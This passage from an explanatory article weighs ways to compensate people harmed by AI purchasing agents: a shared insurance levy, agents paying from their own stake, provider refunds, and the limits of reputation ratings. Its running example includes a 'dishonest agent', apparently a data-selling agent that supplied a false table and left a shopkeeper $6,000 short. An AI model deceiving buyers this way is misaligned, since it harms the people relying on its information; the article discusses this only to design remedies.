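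A shared insurance fund could pay victims even when the culprit has vanished or nobody was at fault. In a market with 10 million purchases a month, a levy of 5 cents on each would raise $500,000, while ordinary errors at the rate above would cost $300,000. But if a faulty update to a popular model spoiled 1% of one month's purchases, the fund would owe $6 million, a full year of levies. Insurance works best when losses are independent, but agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. A flat levy also makes careful owners subsidise careless ones. Existing business insurance may not cover these losses, and the lawyers on Mondaq advise companies to check whether their cyber and crime policies include payments started by an agent.

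The last option is for the agent to pay from its own assets. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. A victim could then sue the agent without identifying its owner. But an owner could give the agent $500, let it place orders worth $8,000 and keep the profits somewhere else, as people sometimes do with shell companies. Kamdar says bluntly that liability "can't be the agent". A stake also sets aside money for victims, without requiring the law to treat software as a person or to excuse the owner from paying the rest.

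For ordinary consumer purchases, the best default is probably for the provider to refund the customer up to a fixed amount and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The customer would not have to find out who in a chain of strangers caused the loss, and the provider would have a reason to choose its partners carefully. The UK fraud scheme already works roughly this way between banks. Businesses that give agents large budgets can negotiate contracts and buy insurance, so a compulsory refund is harder to justify for them. Small firms like the shopkeeper's have little bargaining power and might need the consumer rule.

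### What a bad rating cannot repay

A dishonest agent loses future business when its reputation falls, but this does not compensate the victim. If the data seller lost $10,000 of later sales because of its false table, the shopkeeper would still be $6,000 short. A rating can reasonably replace a legal claim when the loss is too small to pursue, such as the $50 that the research company paid for the table. Ratings can also help an insurer set premiums, so that owners of unreliable agents pay more into the fund.

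The two kinds of penalty should also rest on different evidence. A buyer can sensibly avoid an agent because of several unproven complaints, since they lose little by going elsewhere. Taking $6,000 from the agent's owner on the same complaints would be unfair, and would give competitors a reason to invent some. When a court or a marketplace's dispute process reaches a decision, it could add that decision to the agent's record, where it would be much better evidence than a customer's rating.

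A bad rating may also go to the wrong party. The shopkeeper dealt with the purchasing agent and would blame it, while the data seller would keep a clean record. The complaint would also come late, because the kettles arrived on time and in good condition, and the shopkeeper would not discover until well into the winter that nobody wanted them.
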